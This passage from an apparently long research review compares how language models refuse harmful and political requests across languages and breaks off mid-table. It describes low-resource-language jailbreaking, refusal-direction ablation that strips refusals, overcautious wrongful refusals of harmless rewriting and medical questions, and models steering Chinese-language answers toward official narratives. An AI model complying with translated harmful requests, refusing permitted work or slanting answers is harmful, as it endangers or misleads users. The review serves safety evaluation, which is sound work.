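For example, s is 0.25 if a = 3 and b = 4. Two tight groups that are far apart score close to 1, and two that overlap completely score about 0. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.50 in English but 0.23 in Chinese and 0.22 in German. The harmful requests that the models answered lay between the two groups.

A simple model shows why this leads to missed dangers. Give each request a score for how far it lies along the refusal direction, and suppose that the model refuses everything above 2. Scores within each group vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The averages below are invented, and the refusal rates follow from them:

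| Case | Average harmless score | Average harmful score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |
| Groups closer together | 0 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Both groups score lower | −2 | 2 | 50% | about 0% |

In the last two cases, the model misses half of the harmful requests, even though its refusal direction and cutoff are the same as in English. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests are closer together, lowering the cutoff to 1 catches 84% of harmful requests but also refuses 16% of harmless ones. If both groups score lower but remain as far apart as in English, lowering the cutoff to 0 gives the same results as in English.

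*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* favours the explanation that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in some languages. Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation well, because Llama-3.1-8B separated the two better in Yoruba (0.32) than in Chinese, yet complied with seven times as many harmful requests in Yoruba.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that lower scores explain many of the failures. They extended the test to 23 languages and called a language low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. On average, three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a direction computed from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests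 in low-resource ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the level at which the models refuse.

The 85% figure does not rule out weaker separation. In the invented case where the groups are closer together, a harmful request outscores a harmless one 92% of the time, yet the model still misses half of the harmful requests. The correction that Aziz and colleagues tested provides better evidence. One or two examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the target language were often enough to find a much better cutoff for classifying requests, as one would expect if the scores had mainly shifted. They then used a classifier, set with 32 examples of each kind, to strengthen or weaken the refusal signal. This widened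 the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in low-resource languages from about 34 points to 54.5. The models could evidently detect more danger than they acted on, but the correction did not solve the problem.

In the languages with the least text, even the shared direction breaks down. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the test, using Qwen2.5-14B:

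| Language | Native speakers | Complied with harmful requests | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 380 million | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 47 million | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Separation predicts compliance well here, apart from the order of Bashkir and Tajik, but the number of speakers does not. Belarusian has fewer speakers than Tajik but more language resources, and it is closely related to Russian, which may help. It was also the only one of the four languages whose refusal direction was nearly parallel to the English one. When the researcher strengthened the English refusal signal, compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian but stayed at 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

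### The gap in newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small and date from 2024. The gap has closed in at least some languages for newer models from the largest developers. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran a 2023 test of harmful requests on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. All the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave unsafe replies in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese at rates within one percentage point of their rates in high-resource languages.

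In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) also found translation alone mostly ineffective. They tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. On single requests, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. The test used only 47 requests, so these figures represent about eight and six replies. Language clearly affected how often models gave irrelevant replies (p < 0.001), but its effect on harmful replies was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Every model did best in English, and a larger test might well find a small effect on harmful replies.

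The same researchers also tested longer conversations, using machine translation and then native speakers. The table gives the share of conversations that ended in a harmful reply:

| Language | Automated | Native speakers | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
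| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

With machine translation, the models look much safer in isiZulu than in English. Marx and Dunaiski attribute this to translation so poor that the requests lost their meaning, and isiZulu and isiXhosa did produce more gibberish. But the English rate also rose by 15 points when people took over, even though English needed no translation. The native speakers both corrected the language and adapted to the replies, so the table doesn't separate the two effects. Translation quality probably changes the measured rate, but by less than the rise from 49% to 62% suggests.

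*LSR* (2026), a test in four West African languages, reports that models refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in these languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* included none of the four, so a developer could have closed the gap in Swahili but still have a large one in Igbo or Hausa.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other places tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. People judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of English. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, including in Mandarin and Japanese, but English did worse than other languages on privacy. Both models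 were old when the results came out in January 2026, and most tests ran only once.

Developers also test models in different languages before releasing them. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian and found minimal differences. None of these is a low-resource language by Aziz and colleagues' definition, so the test did not cover the languages where other researchers found the largest gaps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that their output quality varies by language, which is a reason to expect some variation in refusals too.

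### What coverage can explain about Chinese and Russian

The developer's country matters little to how often a model refuses harmful requests in low-resource languages. In Aziz and colleagues' test, refusals fell by similar amounts in a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen (from 85.6% to 28.8%), and an American one, Meta's Llama (from 83.5% to 32.5%). They fell much less in Google's Gemma, which is also American (from 94.5% to 70.3%).

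Weak safety coverage is a less convincing explanation for Chinese and Russian, because both have plenty of training text. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 14.9% of harmful requests in Chinese and 9.6% in English, a difference of about five points. Liu and colleagues found that explicit refusals of political requests about China fell by at least 17 points in Chinese. The models and requests differ, but the effect of weak coverage in Chinese looks too small to explain that drop. Weak coverage also cannot explain why GigaChat and YandexGPT refused so often in Russian, since it should make refusals rarer.

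A defender of this explanation could argue that different developers cover different languages poorly. A Chinese company may well do its political training mainly in Chinese, and its model would then refuse less in English, as Pan and Xu found. But Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese-made models refused more in English. The argument is also hard to test, because developers rarely disclose the languages of their safety data. Meta, for example, did not do so for Llama 2. Frank also found evidence that political and safety refusals can be separate inside a model, so a language covered by one kind of training may not be covered by the other.

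### Wrongful refusals of harmless requests

Safety training that carries over badly can also make a model refuse things it should help with. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate, which is a harmless task. Among five languages other than English, wrongful refusals were most common in Spanish, at over 40% for Gemma 2 9B, and least common in Chinese, at 0.44% for GPT-4o mini.

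These figures do not isolate the effect of language, because the posts in each language came from a different dataset. Im and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal if the model did the rewriting but added a moral comment. In a more closely matched comparison, they found that GPT-4o mini wrongly refused 11.78% of one set of English posts, but only 1.09% of the same posts translated into Chinese. The translation may have softened some of the insults, but that probably doesn't explain all of the tenfold drop.

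Im and colleagues think the Chinese rate is low because models detect less hate in Chinese, not because they do the task better. The invented scores above show the same pattern. When both groups score lower, the model misses more dangers but makes fewer wrongful refusals. Spanish does not fit, since it has plenty of training text and Gemma 2 9B complied with only 2.6% of harmful requests in it. The Spanish posts may have been worse, or Gemma may be oversensitive to Spanish insults.

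The subject of a post also affected refusals. Im and colleagues divided each subject's share of the wrongful refusals by its share of all posts, so a value above 1 means that models refused posts on that subject disproportionately often. In English, the average was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideologies. Political ideologies were the most affected subject in French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. A model can therefore refuse political material more than other material even when the task is harmless and no national censorship law is an obvious cause. A tester could easily mistake this for censorship.

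In medicine, wrongful refusals are rare but more common in low-resource languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on medical questions in nine languages and counted only explicit refusals that gave no useful information. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. In the joint government test, one of the models often refused harmless questions about intellectual property in Farsi that it handled less cautiously in English. Poor coverage seems to increase both wrongful refusals and missed dangers, though missed dangers are the much larger problem.

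### Whether the reasons change too

Nearly all of this research measures how often models refuse. The joint government test is the main exception, because people also read and described the refusals in each language. When someone asked for malware in English, one model refused, called the request unethical, and suggested ethical software development instead. In Farsi, it gave no reason and deflected with general information about software development, without mentioning malware.

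The readers found a justification in every French refusal. Kiswahili refusals ranged from long explanations of the law to short, bare refusals. Korean, Japanese and Farsi replies tended to avoid a direct "no", which Vij and colleagues attribute to norms of politeness. But a model with a weak command of Farsi might also drift to an easier topic, and their examples are not enough to tell which is the cause.

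Automated judges often mislabel such replies. On 400 requests in Japanese, people counted 152 refusals by one model and 224 by the other. The judge found only 67 and 150 of these, so a study that relied on it would have reported refusal rates of 17% and 38% instead of 38% and 56%. In Farsi the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the reply, while in Kiswahili it labelled more replies as refusals than people did. Some of the published differences between languages may therefore come from where a refusal appears in the reply.

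Models sometimes reply in English to requests in other languages, which also complicates matters. One of the models did this for 62% of a set of Japanese requests, and one did it for half of the Cantonese requests. Any reasons in those replies were given in English rather than in the user's language.

Nobody appears to have counted the reasons models give for refusing in a low-resource language. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing multilingual benchmarks for treating safety as only a matter of whether the model refuses, and notes that they often confuse unsafe replies with grammatical errors. A useful study would take only the requests that a model refuses in both English and, say, Zulu, and have native speakers classify the reason given in each language. If poor coverage affects only whether the model detects a danger, the reasons should mostly match.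 If the model also lacks the Zulu to explain itself, refusals without a reason should be more common in Zulu.

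## The case that models learn a separate policy for each language

A model might recognise a sensitive subject equally well in two languages and still handle it differently in each. On this view, a developer's post-training teaches the model to respond to a subject such as the Tiananmen protests one way when asked in Chinese and another way when asked in English. Developer and query language would then interact, because the developer decides which responses the model learns and the language helps select which of them appears.

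Frank made the fullest case for this view in March 2026, using both the replies of small open models and measurements of their activations.

### Detection, routing and output

Frank divides a model's handling of a sensitive subject into three stages:

1. In detection, the model's activations come to differ between sensitive subjects and ordinary ones.
2. In routing, the model connects the subject to a type of reply, such as a plain answer, a refusal, an evasion or an official narrative.
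3. In output, the model writes that reply.

A policy here is the learned link between a subject and a type of reply. Frank argues that post-training mostly changes this link and leaves the model's knowledge of the subject in place. Frank uses the three stages to describe the results and does not claim that each has its own location in the model.

An example with invented numbers shows how a separate policy for each language differs from poor safety coverage. Suppose a model gives a question about Tiananmen a sensitivity score of 4 in both English and Chinese, multiplies the score by a weight for the language, and refuses if the result is above 6. With a weight of 1 for English and 2 for Chinese, the results are 4 and 8, so the model answers in English and refuses in Chinese. Poor safety coverage of Chinese would instead lower the sensitivity score in Chinese, so the model would refuse less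 often in that language.

### The same subjects in English and Chinese

Frank wrote 32 English prompts on eight subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. Each subject has four phrasings: neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative. Each prompt has a counterpart about another country. For example, the counterpart to a prompt on Tiananmen is about the Kent State shootings in the United States. The Chinese-language set has 16 prompts and covers only the accusatory and provocative phrasings.

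Two people read the Chinese replies of four models and labelled them. A reply could have more than one label:

| Model | Developer | Official framing | Evasion | Accurate | Factual errors | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 94% | 12% | 3% | 22% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 9% | 59% | 34% | 19% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 0% | 3% | 88% | 0% | 12% |

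The most accurate model in Chinese came from a Chinese company, so developer origin alone does not predict these results.

The percentages are based on only 16 prompts. Each model answered them under two conditions, giving 32 replies, and one condition was a control in which Frank altered an unrelated direction in the activations. The control made no overall difference, with 29 of 64 replies using official framing in each condition. The 94% for Qwen2.5-7B therefore means about 15 of the 16 prompts. The two readers agreed perfectly on refusals (kappa 1.0) and well on official framing (0.79), but much less on evasion (0.40), so the 59% for Phi-4-mini is the least certain of the main results.

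Frank also counted refusals automatically in both languages, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the remaining Chinese replies for steering from 1 (neutral) to 5 (official talking points):

| Model | Refusals in English, out of 32 | Refusals in Chinese, out of 16 | Steering in other Chinese replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0 | 3 or 4 | 3.75 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0 | 3 or 4 | 1.83 |
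| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0 | 2 | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, is the clearest case. It gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English prompts, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused prompts about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Its English answers make lack of knowledge an unlikely reason for these refusals. The two Qwen3.5 models, by contrast, steered in both languages.

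Two of the counts are uncertain because the paper gives three Chinese refusals for GLM-Z1 and Phi-4-mini in one table and four in another. The human readers also found no refusals by Phi-4-mini or DeepSeek-R1. The automated count may have included some evasions, or the readers may have seen a different set of replies.

The mismatch between the prompt sets is a bigger problem for some models than for others. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate is 12.5% in English and 25% in Chinese, but half of the English prompts are milder than any of the Chinese ones. If all four of its English refusals were to the harsher prompts, it refused comparable prompts at the same rate in both languages, 4 of 16.

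That objection does not apply to the first four models in the table, because they refused none of the English prompts, however harsh. On the accusatory and provocative phrasings, their refusals rose from 0 out of 64 in English to 11 or 13 out of 64 in Chinese. A difference of three prompts in a single model could easily be chance (p = 0.25 on a sign test). The same change in four models is harder to attribute to chance, although all four answered the same 16 prompts, so their results are not independent.

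The change in steering is larger but occurs in fewer models. When GLM-4 did answer in Chinese, it was almost neutral, while GLM-Z1, DeepSeek-R1 and the two older Qwen models shifted considerably towards official accounts.

Frank asked about Kent State and the other counterparts only in English, so the results don't show whether Phi-4-mini has a separate policy for Chinese politics. The model might evade harsh questions about any country when it answers in Chinese, especially since it is small and also made factual errors in 19% of its Chinese replies. Testing this would require asking about other countries in Chinese.

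### Refusing a subject or refusing a phrasing

Frank uses the four phrasings to distinguish censorship from safety training. Some Chinese models refused even the neutral question "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" Phi-4-mini refused only harsher prompts, such as one that called Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator.

If a model refuses a neutral question about a historical event, the subject itself must have triggered the refusal, since the question contains nothing insulting or dangerous. Frank reads such a refusal as censorship. Safety training, by contrast, teaches a model to avoid inflammatory statements, so the refusals it causes should become more common as the phrasing becomes harsher.

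The reasoning is sensible, but the prompts do not test it fairly. Phi-4-mini refused only in Chinese, and every Chinese prompt was accusatory or provocative. The neutral prompts that Chinese models refused were in English. The comparison is therefore between Chinese models in English and an American model in Chinese, so either the language or the developer could explain the difference.

A later experiment gives better evidence that one model's refusals depend on the subject. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 120 prompts in 15 political categories. The model refused all eight prompts about Tiananmen and only one of the other 112. But refusals that depend on the subject don't necessarily come from a censor. A company might, for instance, train a model to avoid elections altogether for fear of bad publicity.

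### What the internal tests show

To study detection, Frank trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 ordinary ones using a model's activations. The probes were right every time in all nine models. This proves very little, because the probes could have separated the prompts however they were labelled. If three points on a sheet of paper are not all in a line, a straight line can separate the red ones from the blue ones however they are coloured. The same is true of 48 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which is what the probe for Qwen3-8B had to separate. When Frank shuffled the labels at random, the probes still reached 100%.

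A harder test was to train the probe on five subjects and try it on a sixth. With the correct labels, accuracy was between 92% and 100% in eight models. With shuffled labels, accuracy on unseen prompts was about 50%, no better than guessing. The models' activations therefore have something in common across sensitive subjects. This held for both GLM-4, which mostly answered accurately in Chinese, and Qwen2.5-7B, which mostly gave the official account, so detecting a sensitive subject does not by itself determine the reply.

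Frank concludes that changing the language of a question changes the model's reply but not its detection of political content. The claim about detection is partly an assumption, because the probes used the main prompt set and the evidence on Chinese replies came from a separate one. Other researchers found that refusal directions are nearly parallel across languages, which makes the claim plausible, but refusing a question is different from detecting that it is political.

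Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, provides another argument for separating detection from routing. Its activations distinguished political prompts, but it refused none in English and only 6.2% in Chinese. Frank infers that its developer never trained it to act on what it detects. By Frank's own reasoning, though, a model that seldom refuses may still steer. Frank also left Yi out of the main results because of problems with the data.

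To study routing, Frank computed a political direction from sensitive and ordinary prompts, in the same way as a refusal direction, and removed it while the models answered. Frank reports that this ended the censorship and produced accurate answers in three of four models. The human-coded replies from those three models show a much smaller change:

| Replies out of 32 | Accurate | Partly accurate | Official evasion |
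|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| Political direction removed | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| Safety direction removed | 14 | 11 | 5 |

When Frank removed the political direction, accurate or partly accurate replies rose from 20 to 24. Removing the direction for ordinary safety refusals raised them to 25, so the table doesn't show that the political direction had a special role.

In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the refusals disappeared but most of the answers were wrong. The model substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the Party. It described the wrong event in 39% of replies and gave the wrong date in another 20%. Frank attributes this to the model storing facts about a subject along the same direction as the instruction to censor it.

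The intervention could also have produced false statements simply by pushing the model far from its usual activations. A strength (α) of 1 removes the direction completely, but Frank used values from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B. At a strength of 8, an activation of (3, 4) whose first number lies along the direction becomes (−21, 4), whereas complete removal would give (0, 4). The replies were incoherent 19% of the time, which fits this explanation. Changing the safety direction produced no wrong events, which counts against it, but the two changes may not have been equally large.

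Frank repeated the Qwen3-8B experiment with separate prompts for choosing the strength and for measuring the result. This repeat cannot confirm that the intervention stops refusals, because the model refused none of the test prompts beforehand. The effect was also narrow. A direction computed from Tiananmen prompts alone reduced refusals about Tiananmen from 100% to zero, while one computed from all eight subjects reduced refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. Qwen3-8B may have several policies for particular subjects rather than a general one for politics.

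In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank makes a more limited claim, that one small component helps trigger a refusal and many later ones strengthen it. Human readers counted 33 refusals in Phi-4-mini's 33 replies to harmful requests. Disabling the suspected trigger left 32 refusals, while disabling ten components spread across the model left 8, so no single component turns refusal on or off by itself.

None of these interventions changed the part of the activations that represents the language. Changing it would directly test whether language selects the policy. An experimenter could give a model a Chinese question that it refuses, replace only the internal signal for "Chinese" with the one for "English", and see whether the model then answers.

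### From refusal to steering

Frank also argues that steering has replaced refusal as the main form of political control. The evidence comes from three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, all asked the 16 Chinese prompts:

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
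| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on the English counterparts. They gave neutral accounts of Kent State and official accounts of Tiananmen.

Refusals rose before the fall from 25% to zero that Frank describes, since the oldest model refused only one prompt. Steering was already high in 2024. The figures fit the simpler description that Qwen models have long steered in Chinese and that the newest ones have also stopped refusing openly. Even this description depends on only four prompts, and the judge marked two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as resembling refusals because they were short censorship scripts.

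Frank did not check the perfect steering scores of 5.00 against human judgements. In a separate sample of 96 replies, Gemini labelled 43 as official evasion, and a human reader agreed about only 14 of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, at least, the human readers also found official framing in nearly every Chinese reply.

Evidence from other models supports the general point better than the Qwen figures do. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives examples of leading Chinese models that change the subject, leave out information or repeat state narratives where older models might have refused. Liu and colleagues found far more deflection in Chinese than in English.

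Chinese regulation may encourage this. According to CEIAS, a provider must submit a set of 2,000 test questions before launching a service. The model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits, and may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. A model that refuses everything near a sensitive subject could exceed the 5% limit, while one that gives the official account can meet both requirements. Nobody has shown that Alibaba changed its models for this reason.

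### The 46-model screen

To see how common politically selective refusals are, Frank put the 32 English prompts and their counterparts to 46 models through OpenRouter. The measure was how much more often a model refused the Chinese subjects than the matching foreign ones. Eight models returned too many errors to use. The other 38 divided as follows:

| Difference in refusals | Models |
|---|---|
| Above 20 points | Baidu's ERNIE and Qwen3-8B (both 74), Amazon Nova (38), Meituan (21) |
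| 10 to 20 points | DeepSeek V3.1 and models from Tencent, Writer and Upstage |
| Within 10 points either way | 29 models, including those tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| About 10 points the other way | GLM-4.5-Air |

Three of the eight models with a difference above 10 points came from companies outside China: Amazon, Writer and Upstage. Most Chinese-made models showed little or no difference. Frank suggests that Amazon Nova's result may come from its training data.

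An earlier run with only eight prompts gave very different results. Between the two runs, Kimi K2 fell from 88 points to 9, DeepSeek V3-0324 fell from 75 to −3, and ERNIE rose from −50 to 74. Frank attributes these swings to the small sample, in which each prompt counts for 12.5 points. Chance alone doesn't explain the largest swings well. If Kimi K2 had a 9% chance of refusing each prompt, it would refuse seven or more out of eight less than once in a million tries. The first eight prompts were probably unusual, or the service behaved differently on the two occasions. Either possibility is a reason for caution about the Chinese results, which come from only 16 prompts.

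The screen's result also conflicts with Frank's own local test of Qwen3-8B, in which the model refused 4 of the same 32 English prompts. That is far too few for a difference of 74 points, so the two tests must differ in what was counted or in the version of the model used.

The screen was in English and counted refusals, so it provides little evidence about whether a model has a separate policy for Chinese. GLM-Z1 would have passed it with no refusals.

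### Larger and newer models

All the models that Frank tested in Chinese are small, with fewer than 10 billion weights. CEIAS provides the best check on larger ones. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models about 40 topics in 37 countries and territories, first in English and then in Mandarin. A typical question was how a country treats its political opposition. The table gives the share of replies on the ten most sensitive topics in which material about China largely displaced the answer:

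| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | about 14% | about 14% |

These results are strong evidence that the effect of language depends on the model. All four companies work under Chinese law, and all four models received the same translated questions, yet the effect ranged from zero to 54 points. GLM-5 shows the same pattern as GLM-Z1, the much smaller Zhipu model that answered well in English but changed its answers in Chinese. Qwen 3.5-397B shows no effect of language. The small Qwen3.5 models showed none either, although they steered heavily in both languages on questions about China itself.

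CEIAS used machine translation, asked each question once and had Claude score the replies. OpenRouter may also have sent requests for the same model to providers with different instructions. These problems could shift the figures by several points, but the errors would have to be very uneven to produce the rise for GLM-5. The results show that language affects models from different Chinese companies differently, but the test included no American model, so it can't establish that the effect is limited to Chinese companies.

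CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages in November 2025. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Because agreement rose only in Chinese, the result counts against the idea that the model's behaviour simply gets worse outside English.

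There is less evidence on the internal mechanism in large models. *Refusal Steering* reports that Qwen3-Next-80B refused to say what young Chinese people think of their political system, then gave a balanced answer when the researchers altered its activations. The information was available to the model, as Frank's account predicts. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank searched nine more models, the largest with 72 billion weights, and found candidates for similar components in each, but did not test whether later components depend on them.

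### Whether post-training creates the policy

A difference between a model's Chinese and English replies doesn't show which stage of training produced it. A model trained on a great deal of Chinese state media may give official accounts in Chinese and plain answers in English without any special post-training. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers could compare the size of one model's language gap before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model hasn't learned to answer questions, so researchers would have to test it by having it continue the openings of articles in each language.

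The closest evidence so far comes from Zhipu's two small models. Frank describes GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 as having the same architecture but different post-training, with extra reasoning training for GLM-Z1. Their steering scores in Chinese were 1.08 and 3.75. If the two models learned from similar pretraining text, and that text alone determined how a model writes about Chinese politics, the scores should have been much closer.

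This account is harder to apply to models from outside China. In the photograph study by Yang and colleagues, Mistral's and Meta's models also steered more in Chinese than in English, though neither company had an obvious reason to teach them a Chinese political policy. Training text is the likelier cause in those models. In Chinese-made models, post-training could add to a tendency that the training text had already produced.

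## The case that companies apply different rules to different languages

A service's filter can treat languages differently, so someone who writes in English might get an answer while someone who writes in Russian gets a stock apology, even though the same model generated an answer for both.

If such filters cause much of the difference between languages, the refusals should use the same wording whatever the question and become less common when someone runs the model without the company's app. They could also start or stop overnight. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a filter for Russian, notes that a company can update a filter without retraining the assistant.

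Most of the evidence concerns Russian politics, because researchers have repeatedly put the same questions about it to chatbots in Russian, Ukrainian and English.

### Bard's refusals to discuss Putin

Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, compared OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard (later replaced by Gemini). They asked the chatbots about Vladimir Putin's government and its war against Ukraine. Further questions about the Russian opposition and about American and Ukrainian politicians showed whether a chatbot avoided politics in general or Putin in particular.

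When asked in Russian, Bard refused to answer questions about Putin 90% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for questions about Joe Biden, Volodymyr Zelensky or the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. It answered questions about Putin much more often in English. These rates come from the 2023 version of the study, as reported by Marinov (2024) in *Don’t Bother Asking AI About the EU Elections*.

If Bard had just worked badly in Russian, it should have failed about as often on Biden as on Putin. A general weakness in Russian explains at most 30 to 40 of the 90 points, and the other 50 to 60 are specific to Putin. Missing information doesn't explain them, because Google Search could find the relevant facts even when Bard refused. Russian state media in the training text doesn't explain them either, because it would more likely teach a model to praise Putin than to avoid mentioning him. Google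 could have trained Bard to refuse or blocked the replies with a filter, and the refusal rate alone can't show which.

Urman and Makhortykh also found that Bard's behaviour generally matched a set of censorship guidelines. The Russian authorities had issued these guidelines, according to leaked data related to the Russian company Yandex. The match doesn't show that Google followed them, because almost any list of risky subjects in Russian would include Putin.

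The chatbots also made false claims more often in Russian and Ukrainian, which gives a company a reason to restrict political answers in those languages. But Bard was more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about the Kremlin's opponents, such as Navalny and Zelensky. A filter meant to prevent errors should have blocked questions about these opponents at least as often as questions about Putin.

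*In Generative AI We Trust* (Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT and Bing Chat were asked to judge whether 25 statements about Covid-19, the war in Ukraine, the Holocaust, climate change and LGBTQ+ debates were true, false or borderline. Each statement appeared once without a source and four times with different sources, for a total of 125 prompts per language. Bing Chat gave no answer to 14% of the Russian prompts and 10% of the Ukrainian ones, but almost always answered the English ones. These figures include nonsensical replies as well as refusals, so an unanswered question need not mean censorship.

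The same prompts asked whether each statement was a conspiracy theory. Bing Chat left that part unanswered for 61% of the Russian prompts and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, sometimes while answering the rest. A filter would more likely have blocked the whole reply, so Bing Chat probably left some of these parts unanswered because it failed to follow long instructions in those languages.

Both chatbots were also more likely to leave a prompt unanswered if it concerned the Holocaust or the war. Kuznetsova and colleagues suggest that the developers may have added restrictions on these subjects. Restrictions on discussing the Holocaust look more like a company's general caution than obedience to Russian censors. ChatGPT declined far less often than Bing Chat, although both ran on OpenAI's models. That suggests the product made a difference, but the two may have used different versions of the model.

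### Later tests of Gemini

Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as information warriors?*, tested Google's chatbot before and after it changed from Bard to Gemini. They manually entered 28 questions about common Kremlin claims, such as whether Ukraine had invented the Bucha massacre, in which Russian forces killed Ukrainian civilians in 2022. They sent all the questions through the University of Bern's network, so differences between languages cannot come from the user's location.

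| Language | No answer, October 2023 (Bard) | No answer, May 2024 (Gemini) | Accurate, October 2023 | Accurate, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | at most 25% | 64% | 75% |
| Ukrainian | 0% | 21% | 96% | 61% |
| Russian | 21% | 29% | 56% | 25% |

Of the 28 questions, the number left unanswered rose only from six to eight in Russian, but from none to six in Ukrainian. Gemini declined in all three languages to say whether Putin was responsible for war crimes. In other cases, it replied in Russian that a definite answer was impossible. One such question was whether Ukraine's Azov regiment consisted entirely of Nazis, a claim Bard had rejected. Those replies lowered the accuracy figure but did not count as refusals.

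Marinov found broader restrictions in a test of 12 questions in German, English and Russian, published in May 2024. Gemini refused every political question except whether China is democratic, which it answered with a clear no in German but vaguely in English and Russian. Google told Marinov that it restricts most election-related questions because of the known limitations of language models, and sends users to Google Search instead. Urman and Makhortykh found in their follow-up that Gemini restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

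Google's statement shows that at least some of the refusals were company policy. The tests also suggest that Google had moved towards refusing political questions in every language. The gap between languages can therefore shrink because a company extends its restrictions to more languages, which doesn't help Russian speakers. But Google replaced the underlying model at the same time, so a changed filter may not be the only reason for the new results.

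The other chatbots changed as well. In October 2023, Perplexity failed to answer 86% of the Russian questions properly because it had trouble writing Russian. By May 2024, it answered 82% of them accurately. Someone who saw only the October figure could easily have mistaken its poor Russian for a strict rule about Russian politics.

### Yandex's Alice in English and Russian

Google is a foreign company in Russia, whereas Yandex is the country's largest technology company and its assistant, Alice, is subject to Russian law. In January 2026 the Policy Genome project published an EU-funded audit of Alice, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The project's founder describes the results in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026). According to Respublica, a Lithuanian campaign group, the project asked each chatbot seven questions about the war in English, Ukrainian and Russian,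 and two evaluators scored the 126 replies.

| Chatbot | Language | Result | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | English | Refused | 6 of 7 (86%) |
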